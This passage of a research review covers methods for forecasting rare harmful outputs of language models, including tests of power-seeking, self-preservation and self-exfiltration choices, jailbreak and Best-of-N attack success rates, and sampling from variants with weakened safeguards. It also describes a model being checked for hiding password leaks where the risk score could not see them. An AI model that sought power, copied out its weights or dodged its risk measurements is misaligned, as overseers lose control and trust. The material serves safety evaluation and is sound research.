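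The largest deployments are a weaker test than their size suggests, because Jones and colleagues built them by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 prompts. A deployment of 500,000 therefore contained many repeats and no prompt worse than the worst of those 100,000. They acknowledge that this slightly understates the aggregate risk of deployments of more than 100,000 prompts.

### Sampling whole answers

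The tests described so far used the probability of particular words. To test the method on a more realistic measure, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used two sets of instructions for writing prompts, one of which made the attacks harder by requiring each prompt to include the dangerous question itself. They kept only the cases in which no prompt in a first batch of 100 got the keyword into half of its answers, because a developer who had already found such a prompt would not need a forecast.

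For each remaining case, they scored 10,000 prompts, using 100 answers per prompt, or 500 if fewer than ten prompts had produced the keyword. The evaluation sets again ranged from 100 to 1,000 prompts, but the deployments were much smaller than before, from 1,000 to 10,000 prompts.

The mean log error for the worst-query risk was 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. The absolute error is reported as 0.12 in the appendix but 0.172 in the main text. The log-normal baseline did not work because too many prompts had a measured probability of zero, so the team compared the forecasts with a simple assumption that the worst deployment prompt would be no worse than the worst evaluation prompt. That assumption had an absolute error of 0.29 and a log error of 0.47, so the fitted line predicted much of the rise in risk.

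Forecasts are most useful to a developer when every evaluation prompt stays below 0.5 but some deployment prompt exceeds it. The method forecast a value above 0.5 in 75% of these cases. This figure does not include false alarms, where the method forecast a dangerous prompt that never appeared. The mean log error for behaviour frequency was 0.76, about the same as in the keyword tests.

These results are encouraging, but the log error of 0.17 is not directly comparable with the 1.7 from the main misuse tests. The deployments were at most 100 times as large as the evaluation set, and sometimes the same size. The probabilities were also much higher, and when a prompt's true probability is near 1, a forecast cannot overestimate it by much.

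### Forecasting misaligned actions

A model can give a harmful answer even when the user is not malicious. Companies adapt a model to their products with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. Jones and colleagues asked whether a few out of many harmless system prompts would make a model choose a misaligned action.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 35 system prompts for each combination of 21 fields of work, 15 tones, three levels of detail and three degrees of reliance on examples, for a total of 99,225. It also wrote 107 questions, each with one misaligned option and one acceptable option. Of these, 41 were about power-seeking, 33 about self-preservation and 33 about self-exfiltration, in which a model moves its weights or important information elsewhere. In one power-seeking question, a government agency asks for help, and the misaligned option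 is to create new policies instead of analysing existing ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the target model, and the elicitation probability was its probability of choosing the misaligned option.

The table gives the mean errors for the worst-query risk, which here is the highest probability of a misaligned choice under any system prompt in the deployment.

| Cases | Gumbel-tail, absolute error | Log-normal, absolute error | Gumbel-tail, log error | Log-normal, log error |
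|---|---|---|---|---|
| All single questions | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Single questions where no evaluation prompt exceeded 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Random groups of ten questions | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Jones and colleagues' summary gives the figures for all questions, including those where the evaluation set had already revealed the misaligned choice and a forecast adds little. On the remaining questions, the Gumbel-tail method's error was nearly three times as large as on all questions, and its advantage over the baseline was smaller.

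The two methods were about equally accurate on groups of questions. The team summarised each group's ten probabilities under a system prompt by their average, geometric average or minimum, and forecast the highest value of that summary. The log-normal method had slightly lower absolute error, and the Gumbel-tail method had lower log error. Their errors still tended to go in opposite directions, with the log-normal method underestimating the risk in about 80% of these forecasts and the Gumbel-tail method in about 22%.

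The difference between the two methods' errors was again much larger for behaviour frequency, here the share of system prompts under which the model would more likely than not choose the misaligned option. The Gumbel-tail method had a mean log error of 1.05, a factor of about 11, while the baseline had a mean log error of 4.10, a factor of more than 12,000.

Jones and colleagues caution that they used a fairly small set of synthetic questions, and that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in an open-ended task. The results are better evidence that the forecasting method works for this kind of test than of how often Claude would seek power in actual use.

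### Choosing which model should write the attacks

The team also tried the forecasts on a practical decision in red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its failures. A tester with a fixed budget can generate many prompts with a cheap model, or fewer with an expensive one that may write better attacks. The forecasts can indicate which choice will produce the most effective prompt.

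Jones and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, treating Sonnet as 10 to 100 times more expensive. At 10 times the price, a budget might buy 50,000 prompts from Haiku or 5,000 from Sonnet. They took between 100 and 1,000 prompts from each model, extended each model's line to the number of prompts the budget would buy, and picked the model with the higher forecast.

The forecasts were right about which model was better in 63% of 223 settings. Always choosing the model that was better more often would have been right in 54%. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, so mistakes were more common when the difference was smaller and a wrong choice mattered less.

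The forecasts tended to be too high, and by more the longer the extrapolation. A tester who ignored this bias might choose Haiku, the cheaper model, too often, because the same budget buys more Haiku prompts and so requires a longer extrapolation.

Red-teaming suits the method in one important way, because the tester will draw the remaining prompts from the same generator. Unlike a forecast of harm after release, a red-teaming forecast therefore doesn't depend on whether the generated prompts resemble those of real users.

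### What the tests validated

In all these experiments, the evaluation prompts and the "deployment" prompts came from the same generator with the same instructions. The tests show how well a developer can predict the worst of 90,000 generated prompts from a few hundred others. They don't measure how closely either set resembles what users would send.

Jones and colleagues write that they do not study differences between evaluation and deployment prompts, "only shifts in the total number of queries." They argue that past prompts may represent future ones for many kinds of risk, so a developer could draw the evaluation set from usage records or a small beta test. They accept that users may find new applications, attackers may adapt to the model, and a beta test cannot account for changes over time. They also suggest that developers continue forecasting after release, using real prompts to keep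 correcting the forecasts.

This is a reasonable way to use the extrapolation, but it replaces the learned generator with real prompts, so it doesn't justify a forecast made from generated prompts alone. The worst real prompts also may not follow as straight a line as the worst generated ones. One model following one set of instructions may produce fairly uniform prompts, while real users have many different purposes and write in many different ways.

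The red-teaming experiment suggests that the choice of generator matters. In the example that Jones and colleagues plot, prompts from Sonnet had a higher worst-query risk than the same number of prompts from Haiku, and the risk rose with a steeper slope as the number of prompts increased. Pernice and Aranguri note in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the pattern may reflect how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a dataset more than how a model's answers vary in a given situation. If so, a developer can't measure the slope with one generator and assume that it will hold for users.

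The tests were also much smaller than a real deployment. Jones and colleagues note that their deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than their evaluation sets, and small enough to serve as evaluation sets themselves. Measuring the true answer at a larger scale would have taken millions or billions of prompts. They expect the method to extend easily to that range because it needs only "slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot". But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion extends the line by six factors of ten, about three times as far as going from 1,000 to 90,000, and in their own red-teaming results the bias grew as they extrapolated further.

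Angell and colleagues' successful prediction on reworded requests has a similar limitation. xAI's Grok-3 wrote 25 versions of each of 309 requests. The team split the versions at random, so almost every request would have had versions in both the evaluation and deployment sets. The prediction was therefore tested on new wordings but on hardly any new requests.

### Later tests by other researchers

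System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, do not appear to include Gumbel-tail forecasts yet, although a developer could use the method internally without publishing the results. Outside researchers would also find it hard to repeat the original misuse tests. Schwarzer and Niekum chose not to, because replication would require releasing material that could help someone cause harm.

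They instead tested the method on a harmless measure, using prompts written by people. They took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, fitting the line to samples of 44 prompts and repeating each test 200 times.

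For each of the eleven models, the forecasts were too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where a model's forecasts were worst, the highest measured probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. In the Gemma family, the factor was 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

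These figures do not directly contradict the original results. A sample of 44 is less than half as large as the smallest evaluation set that Jones and colleagues used, and reporting each model's worst deployment size makes the errors look larger. The direction of the error is more troubling, because these forecasts were too low while the original misuse forecasts were usually too high.

A larger evaluation set did not fix the problem. In another test, Schwarzer and Niekum used a broader set of 121,097 WildChat prompts, a similar measure of offensive words, and deployments ten times the size of the evaluation set. Forecasts for the smallest Qwen3 model were too low on average when made from 1,000 prompts, slightly too high from 5,000, and much too high from 25,000.

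## Whether the shape of the tail can be trusted

Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts went from too low to too high as the size of the evaluation set changed. This suggests that the tail was not straight, because a straight tail would have given about the same average error at every size. For rare harm, two departures from a straight line matter most. The tail can stop rising because no prompt from the generator is very effective, or it can jump because a few prompts are far more effective than the rest.

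### A ceiling on how well prompts work

The Gumbel-tail method assumes that a large enough sample of prompts will include one that almost always causes harm. This assumption would fail if even the most harmful prompt the generator can write causes harm only 1% of the time.

In the running example, where the worst of 1,000 prompts has $p=0.001$, the line reaches the ceiling of 0.01 at about 26,000 prompts. At a million prompts the forecast is 0.054, about five times too high, and at a billion it is 0.29. The forecast of behaviour frequency is worse, because the line gives a positive frequency for every threshold below 1, while the true frequency above 0.01 is zero. The tester has no warning, because the worst prompt in the evaluation set is only a tenth of the ceiling.

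Some ceilings come from the way testers measure harm. If the score is the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, even a prompt that always produced a harmful answer might score well below 1, because the model could word its answer differently. The forecast for that sentence would then be too high, but the ceiling would not make the model any safer.

Schwarzer and Niekum found signs in real data that some scores have a ceiling. They used 5,000 WildChat prompts to forecast the highest score among 50,000, for several kinds of score. For reply length, toxicity and the probability of an offensive first word, the forecasts were higher than sampling noise and the local curvature of the tail would predict. Samples from a uniform distribution, which has a hard upper limit, gave an error of similar size in the same direction. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the errors varied erratically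 with the size of the evaluation set.

### A rare kind of prompt that works much better

Now suppose that the tail has no ceiling, but one prompt in 50,000 contains a jailbreak (a phrasing that gets around the model's safety training), and these prompts cause harm 60% of the time. All other prompts follow the line from the running example. An evaluation set of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing no jailbreak, in which case the forecast is the same as before.

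| Prompts in deployment | Forecast for the worst prompt | Actual worst if prompts have a ceiling of 0.01 | Chance that a jailbreak appears, making the actual worst at least 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 0.021 | 0.01 | 86% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 0.01 | Almost 100% |

At a million prompts, the forecast is 11 times too low. For behaviour frequency, the forecast is about two million times too low. On the line, about 1 in $10^{11}$ prompts cause harm more than half the time, but the true share is 1 in 50,000. A million prompts would include about 20 jailbreaks, which would produce 12 harmful answers on average, compared with about 3 from all the prompts above the 1-in-1,000 level on the line.

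In the other 2% of evaluation sets, one jailbreak is among the 1,000 prompts. It becomes the top point and pulls the fitted line toward it. The forecast for a million prompts rises from 0.054 to above 0.999, and the forecast frequency becomes about 1 in 900, which is over 50 times too high. The tester would at least know that the jailbreak exists.

Schwarzer and Niekum give the chance that a rare kind of prompt is missing from the evaluation set but present in deployment. If it makes up a share $\epsilon$ of prompts, and the two sets contain $m$ and $N$ prompts, the chance is

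$$(1-\epsilon)^m\big[1-(1-\epsilon)^N\big].$$

This is close to 1 whenever $m\epsilon$ is small and $N\epsilon$ is large, as is usual for a developer before release. The paper writes the forecast's error as a noise term plus a curvature term minus an occupancy term. The occupancy term is the gap between the worst prompt of the missing kind and the worst of the other prompts. Noise and curvature can be detected in the evaluation scores, but the occupancy term can't, so no method that uses only those scores can correct for it.

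Checking that the evaluation prompts resemble real ones overall doesn't solve this either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, for large enough $N$, two distributions of scores can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference and still differ by an arbitrarily large amount at the one-in-$N$ level. Their construction adds a high-risk component with a weight of only $2/N$.

### Estimating the shape from the data

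A tester could try to estimate the shape of the tail instead of assuming it, usually by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the scores above a high threshold. The fit gives an estimate of the shape parameter $\gamma$, which is negative for a bounded tail and positive for a heavy one.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested how reliable such estimates are. Four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo) each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of sentence openings. The Detoxify classifier then scored each completion for toxicity. Zhou asked whether two models with practically the same average toxicity, and the same average over the worst tenth of their completions, could still have differently shaped tails.

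Zhou fixed the rules for a positive answer before the main runs:

- Admissibility: the two models must match on both averages within set tolerances, and each must have at least 500 scores above the threshold.
- Goodness of fit: a standard test must not reject the generalized Pareto distribution for either model.
- Threshold stability: moving the threshold by two percentile points must change each estimate of $\gamma$ by less than 0.05.
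- Effect size: the two estimates must differ by more than 0.10, and their 95% intervals must not overlap.

No pair of models passed, although three results would have looked like discoveries without these rules.

In the earliest case, a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding random noise to the inputs of Qwen2.5-3B seemed to raise $\gamma$ from 0.69 to 0.97. But only 100 scores lay above the threshold, and with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. The pilot data had passed the goodness-of-fit test, so passing it did not guarantee that the sample was large enough.

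In the full runs, all four models appeared to have very heavy tails, with $\gamma$ between 0.91 and 1.21 at the 95th percentile. Detoxify's scores are probabilities and cannot exceed 1, so many toxic completions score just below 1. For Mistral-Nemo, raising the threshold to the 99th percentile changed the estimate from 1.21 to −1.01, which would mean a sharply bounded tail. Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which have no upper limit. At the 99th percentile, the estimates then fell between −0.18 and 0.00, so none of the models still appeared to have a heavy tail, and all four passed the goodness-of-fit test.

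The last false positive depended on the choice of threshold. Of the five thresholds Zhou tried on the log-odds scale, only the 97th percentile gave a pair of models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, that met every requirement except stability. Their estimates differed by 0.139. Qwen's estimate varied across thresholds with a standard deviation of 0.168, so a difference of that size could easily come from picking a convenient threshold.

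Zhou's negative result is weak evidence that tail shapes are the same. Only one of the six pairs matched on the averages and so could test the question, and its difference of 0.095 was just under the required 0.10. Zhou also chose the 99th percentile for the main comparison after seeing the data, which leaves about 300 scores per model, fewer than the 500 that the rules require. With a second scoring method, based on how improbable each completion was under another model, the generalized Pareto distribution failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model at every threshold tried.

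The study says more about how much data a shape estimate needs. To detect a difference $\Delta$ between two values of $\gamma$ with 80% power at the 5% level, each model needs at least

$$n\geq\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2(1+\gamma)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

scores above the threshold. For $\Delta=0.10$ and $\gamma$ near zero that is about 1,570 scores, or 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile. In simulations, Zhou's stricter rules needed a true difference of about 0.15 to reach the same power with that many scores.

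By the same theory, a single estimate of $\gamma$ has a standard error of about $(1+\gamma)/\sqrt{n}$. With the ten scores that the Gumbel-tail method uses, an estimate of zero would have a standard error of about 0.3 and a 95% interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.6. These figures are rough because the formula is meant for large samples. The interval includes tails with a low ceiling and tails heavy enough to make the forecast useless. Jones and colleagues avoid this noise by fixing $\gamma$ at zero, but ten points are far too few to test whether that is right.

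Even a slightly negative shape parameter matters over a long extrapolation. With Mistral-Nemo's value of −0.18, one in a thousand of the scores above the threshold exceeds it by more than $4.0\sigma$, compared with $6.9\sigma$ for an exponential tail. Zhou measured the toxicity of single answers, not elicitation probabilities, so these values don't carry over directly to the misuse forecasts.

The choice of scale is a further assumption. In the running example, the odds of harm are about 1 in 10,000 for the tenth-worst prompt and 1 in 1,000 for the worst. A straight line on the log-odds scale makes the odds rise tenfold with every tenfold increase in prompts, which gives a forecast of 0.09 at 100,000 prompts and 0.5 at a million. A straight line on the score that Jones and colleagues use gives 0.021 and 0.054. Between the tenth-worst prompt and the worst, the probabilities on the two lines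 stay within 10% of each other, too close to distinguish with ten noisy points.

### Training the model to fit the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. They point out that ordinary safety training doesn't necessarily do this, because it could lower every score by the same factor, which would leave the tail's shape unchanged.

In the jailbreak example, suppose that safety training doubles every log-probability, which squares every elicitation probability. The jailbreaks now work 36% of the time instead of 60%, and the forecast for a million prompts falls from 0.054 to 0.003. The model is safer, but the worst prompt's elicitation probability is now about 120 times the forecast instead of 11 times.

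Their training procedure imitates the forecasting problem. At each step they split a large set of prompts at random into a small evaluation set and a large "deployment" set, fit the line to the worst evaluation prompts, and adjust the model to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{j} w_j\big(\hat Q_j-Y_j\big)^2.$$

Here $Y_j$ is the measured score of the $j$-th worst deployment prompt and $\hat Q_j$ is the line's forecast for it. The sum covers the deployment prompts that lie beyond the reach of the evaluation set, and the weights $w_j$ make each tenfold range of deployment sizes count equally. A further penalty discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

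The main language-model test was a game in which Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model, so an evaluation set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords held out from training, the procedure cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which makes a typical error in log-probability about eight times smaller. Directly training the model to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced the squared error by factors below 6.

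The gains elsewhere were less consistent. In a simple navigation task, the procedure reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than ordinary training for higher reward. A first attempt with an 8-billion-parameter model reduced it by a factor of only 1.44, partly because that model leaked the password so readily that there was little forecast error to remove. On toxic WildChat prompts, a version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets.

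Training a model against its own risk estimate can improve the estimate for the wrong reason, because a model that leaks on almost every prompt is easy to forecast. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard and with a fixed split of the prompts, the squared error on held-out passwords fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk score, and the gentler version penalises rises above the original value.

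A model can also become predictable because it has stopped working. In the first runs on WildChat prompts, the trained models collapsed, and most of their replies to ordinary prompts consisted of asterisks. Yet the squared error for a 4-billion-parameter model fell from 6.89 to 0.03. The penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour covered only the start of the model's hidden reasoning, while the damage was at the start of the visible reply. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for the method.

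They also checked whether trained models had moved the leak to later in the reply, where the risk score could not detect it. In 8,064 sampled replies per model, an untrained 4-billion-parameter model leaked the password 388 times, 170 of them only after the first word or word fragment. The trained model did not leak it in any of its sampled replies. This is reassuring for the password game, but a developer would need a similar check for each new behaviour, using a measurement that was not used in training.

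Developers who use the procedure still need to know what kinds of prompt will arrive. The procedure straightened the tail in the password game because the training set included the optimised attacks. A developer who has never seen a particular kind of jailbreak can't include it in the training set, and so has no reason to expect its scores to fall on the line.

### Repeated attempts at the same request

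Attackers can also send the same request many times, perhaps with small variations, until one works. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast how the share of requests that succeed at least once grows with the number of attempts. They extrapolate from few attempts to many on a fixed set of requests, whereas the Gumbel-tail method extrapolates from few prompts to many.

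Their method assumes that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a large number of attempts $N$, the share of requests that still haven't succeeded shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. If $A_n$ is the measured share of requests that succeeded within $n$ attempts, the forecast for $N$ attempts is

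$$A_N\approx1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For example, if 70% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and $\alpha=0.3$, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is $1-0.3\times0.1^{0.3}$, or about 85%. A larger $\alpha$ means the success rate grows faster (one sentence in the paper has this reversed).

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, with three attack methods, two target models and two graders. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts, made from 100 attempts per request, missed the measured success rate by 1.66 percentage points on average. Forecasts that took each request's observed success rate as exact missed by 12.04 points. They were too low because they gave any request that failed all 100 times no chance of ever succeeding.

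The number of attempts also changed which attack looked more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the spelling and capitals of a request succeeded less often on the first attempt than suffixes written by a trained attack model, but had overtaken them by the 15th attempt.

These errors are far smaller than those of the misuse forecasts, but the task is easier because the tester has already seen every request and extrapolates to ten times as many attempts, where the success rates were all above 70%. Feng and colleagues warn that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the chosen set of requests under a particular attack, and may change if the requests do.

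Like the Gumbel method, the beta distribution relies on an assumption about the tail, which is that every request will succeed if it is attempted enough times. If 20% of requests could never succeed, the true curve in the example would level off at 80%, but the forecast for 100,000 attempts would be 96%. Tests that stop at 1,000 attempts can't show whether such requests exist.

### What a forecaster should publish

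A forecast should come with an interval. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, a growth rate estimated from ten points has a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 2.2 times the estimate. In the running example, if the tenth-worst prompt is held fixed, the forecast of 0.054 for a million prompts becomes a range of about 0.008 to 0.47. Feng and colleagues derive a similar interval by putting the upper and lower limits for $\alpha$ into their formula. Both intervals cover only the chance error in fitting the assumed shape, so the true uncertainty is larger.

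A threshold plot helps test that shape. Zhou recommends reporting the estimate of $\gamma$, with its interval, across a range of thresholds. For the Gumbel-tail method, the equivalent is repeating the forecast with the worst 10, 20, 50 and 100 prompts. If the tail is straight, the forecasts should agree within their intervals, while a steady drift suggests it bends. The bend is hard to measure. When Schwarzer and Niekum estimated the curvature for reply length, widening the range of scores they used reversed its sign. The forecaster should also repeat the calculation on another reasonable scale, such as log-odds, and fix the number of points, the scale and the pass mark before looking at the results.

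Neither check can reveal a kind of prompt that is missing from the evaluation set, so the most informative test is a larger sample not used in the fit. A developer who forecasts from 1,000 prompts could measure another 150,000, which would have a 95% chance of including a jailbreak that makes up 1 in 50,000 prompts. The developer should publish the forecast for the worst prompt alongside the measured result at several sample sizes up to 150,000. A forecast for a deployment of a billion prompts would still depend on the assumed shape of the tail, because the deployment would be about 6,700 times larger than the biggest sample tested.

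## Measuring a very small probability for a single prompt

A tail forecast requires accurate elicitation probabilities for the worst evaluation prompts, and measuring small probabilities takes many samples. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries has a 99% chance of producing none in 100 tries, so it will probably look safe. To measure its probability to within about a third, a tester needs to see about ten harmful answers, which takes about 100,000 tries. Doing this for 1,000 generated prompts takes about 100 million tries.

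Taking fewer samples can ruin the forecast. Suppose all 1,000 prompts have a true probability of 1 in 10,000, and the tester samples 100 answers to each. About ten prompts will return one harmful answer by chance. Their measured probability will be 0.01, 100 times too high, and the other 990 will measure zero. The Gumbel-tail method uses the ten worst prompts, so it would fit its line entirely to these chance errors.

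Jones and colleagues mostly avoided using this much compute by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. In 2026, several groups published methods that use less compute to estimate the probability of any harmful answer.

### Sampling from a less safe variant

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling on answers, which they draw from a variant of the target model with weaker safeguards. They create this variant without retraining by adjusting the model's internal activity as it generates text.

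Let $M(o\mid x)$ be the probability that the target gives answer $o$ to prompt $x$, and let $q(o\mid x)$ be the same probability for the variant. As before, $C$ is the grader. The elicitation probability is the total probability of all harmful answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q$ turns it into an average over the variant's answers:

$$p(x)=\sum_o M(o\mid x)\,C(o)=\sum_o q(o\mid x)\,\frac{M(o\mid x)}{q(o\mid x)}\,C(o)=\mathrm{E}_{o\sim q}\big[w(o)\,C(o)\big],$$

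where the weight is $w(o)=M(o\mid x)/q(o\mid x)$. With $k$ answers from the variant, the estimate is

$$\hat p(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}w(o_i)\,C(o_i).$$

Each term in this sum has an expected value of $p(x)$, as long as the variant can give every harmful answer that the target can. Their average is therefore an unbiased estimate of $p(x)$, however small $k$ is.

Suppose the target gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the variant does so half the time, with the same harmful answers in the same proportions. An estimate from 500 of the variant's answers has a typical error of 4.5% of the true rate. Direct sampling would need five million answers to be as accurate, so in this ideal case the variant cuts the number of samples by a factor of 10,000.

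Calculating the weights requires both models' probabilities for every token (a word or word fragment) in the answer, so an outside auditor who can only send prompts to a closed model can't use the method.

### When the variance explodes

Real variants don't give harmful answers in the same proportions as the target. The effect on the error follows from the variance of the estimate:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat p(x)]=\frac1k\left(\sum_o\frac{M(o\mid x)^2}{q(o\mid x)}\,C(o)-p(x)^2\right).$$

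The sum becomes very large if the variant almost never gives some harmful answer that the target gives more often. Suppose the target's 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer is split evenly between two kinds. The variant gives the first kind half the time but the second kind once in a million tries. An answer of the second kind then has a weight of $0.00005/0.000001=50$.

A tester who samples 500 answers has only a 0.05% chance of seeing the second kind, so almost every run will give an estimate of about 0.00005, half the true value. About one run in 2,000 will include an answer of the second kind, which alone adds $50/500=0.1$ and makes the estimate 1,000 times too high. The average over many runs is still correct, but a tester normally does one run and gets the low figure. The tester couldn't detect the problem from that run, because all the weights in it look similar.

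The ideal variant would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight would then equal $p(x)$, so a single sample would give the exact probability. Building this variant would require already knowing which answers are harmful and how likely each one is, so Angell and colleagues look for the closest approximation among the variants they can make.

Long answers make the problem worse, because the weight is the product of one factor per token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% on each token, always in the same direction, the weight after 200 tokens is off by a factor of about 17,000.

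Angell and colleagues limit this in two ways. They can blend the variant with the target at each token, so that every token keeps at least a share $\alpha$ of its probability under the target. No single factor in the weight can then exceed $1/\alpha$. They can also switch to the target after the first few tokens, which makes every later factor exactly 1. With $\alpha=0.5$ and a switch after ten tokens, no weight could exceed $2^{10}=1{,}024$.

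The team also had to choose how far to weaken the safeguards. A variant with weaker safeguards gives more harmful answers, but its probabilities differ more from the target's. The team tried combinations of settings on 10% of the requests, chose the one whose probabilities best matched the target's harmful answers, and used it for every request. For every target model, the chosen variant had a lower mean squared error than the others they compared it with.

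### How accurate the estimates were

The main test used the five safety-trained models and 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT described earlier. For each request, Angell and colleagues estimated the target's probability of giving a harmful answer from 1,000 of the variant's answers, and compared it with the share of harmful answers among 10,000 from the target. Most of the estimates were close to that share. They report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

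The evidence is much stronger for probabilities near 1 in 1,000 than near 1 in 10,000, because direct measurements are less precise for rarer harm. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval from 0.0005 to 0.0018. One harmful answer in 10,000 gives an interval from 0.0000025 to 0.00056, so an estimate could be wrong by a factor of five and still agree with the direct measurement. The team also left out every request for which the direct sample contained no harmful answers. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 had a 10% chance of being included, and its direct measurement would then have been at least ten times too high.

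Angell and colleagues also tested harmless requests that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. They used 20 questions for each fault and two target models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The weighted estimates were at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and their advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault. A tester gains little from building a variant when the fault appears in one answer in ten.

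### Extrapolating from less safe models

Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe variant, but they replace the weights with a trend line. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, creates a series of models between the variant and the target. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The in-between models use a blend of the two sets of scores:

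$$\ell_\alpha=\alpha\,\ell_{\text{target}}+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{variant}}.$$

This is the variant at $\alpha=0$ and the target at $\alpha=1$. Pernice and Aranguri found that once the rate of harmful answers is below about 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ rises. They measure the rate at values of $\alpha$ where harmful answers are common enough to count, fit the line, and extend it to $\alpha=1$.

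For example, suppose 30% of answers are harmful at $\alpha=0.5$ and 3% at $\alpha=0.7$. The rate falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in $\alpha$, so the forecast for the target is $0.03\times10^{-1.5}$, or about 1 in 1,000. If the tester sampled 100 answers at each setting and happened to see six harmful ones instead of three at $\alpha=0.7$, the forecast would be nearly six times higher. The actual procedure uses steps of 0.05, so it usually has more points and is less sensitive to any one of them.

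Pernice and Aranguri tested one target model, Qwen 3 4B, on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. They kept the requests that produced no harmful answer in 100 tries and split them into two groups by whether they produced any in 100,000 tries. Logit Path Extrapolation separated the two groups as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers.

This measures how well the method ranks prompts. The method could rank them perfectly and still make every probability ten times too high. Good ranking would help a tester find the ten worst prompts in a large set, but the Gumbel-tail method also needs their actual probabilities, and the 30-fold figure does not measure how accurate those estimates would be.

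The method also beat importance sampling on the same test, but Pernice and Aranguri sampled from the unblended variant and weighted its complete answers, without the blending and early handover that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights. The result therefore doesn't show which method is better when both are well tuned. If the true relationship bends between the last measured setting and $\alpha=1$, more samples will not correct the extrapolated estimate, a weakness that importance sampling avoids in principle. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical finding and may not hold elsewhere.

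### Rewriting answers a piece at a time

A tester can also find rare answers without building a less safe variant. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a technique that physicists and chemists use to study rare molecular events. They give each answer a score $s(o)$ for the property of interest, then sample from a distribution that favours high scores:

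$$M_\lambda(o\mid x)=\frac{e^{\lambda s(o)}\,M(o\mid x)}{Z(\lambda)}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ favours high scores more strongly, and $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tester can't sample from this distribution directly, so the method starts with an ordinary answer and keeps revising it. At each step it cuts the answer at a random point and has the model write a new ending. The new answer replaces the old one if it scores higher, or with probability $e^{-\lambda d}$ if it scores lower, where $d$ is the drop in score. This rule is exact for answers of fixed length. After enough steps, the answers follow $M_\lambda$. Dorman and colleagues repeat the process with several values of $\lambda$, then weight and combine the results to recover the original probabilities.

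They tested this on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on simple children's stories, by measuring how often it wrote text that was hard to read, unusually likely or unusually unlikely. Both the new method and direct sampling generated about 400 million tokens for each measure. The new method measured probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could detect. It also produced examples of the rare text, which was often one syllable repeated dozens of times.

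The most extreme estimates are rough. Some changed by almost their full value when the team doubled the number of steps, and the team concludes only that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. It had no direct measurements that far into the tail to compare them with.

It is also unclear how well the method would work for harm, because it needs a score that rises gradually as an answer gets closer to the rare behaviour. If a grader gives every refusal a score of zero, the score doesn't show which refusals are closer to becoming harmful answers. Dorman and colleagues say testers would have to build a smoother substitute score in such cases. The number of tokens is another obstacle, since testing 1,000 prompts at 400 million tokens each would take 400 billion.

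### Copying promising partial answers

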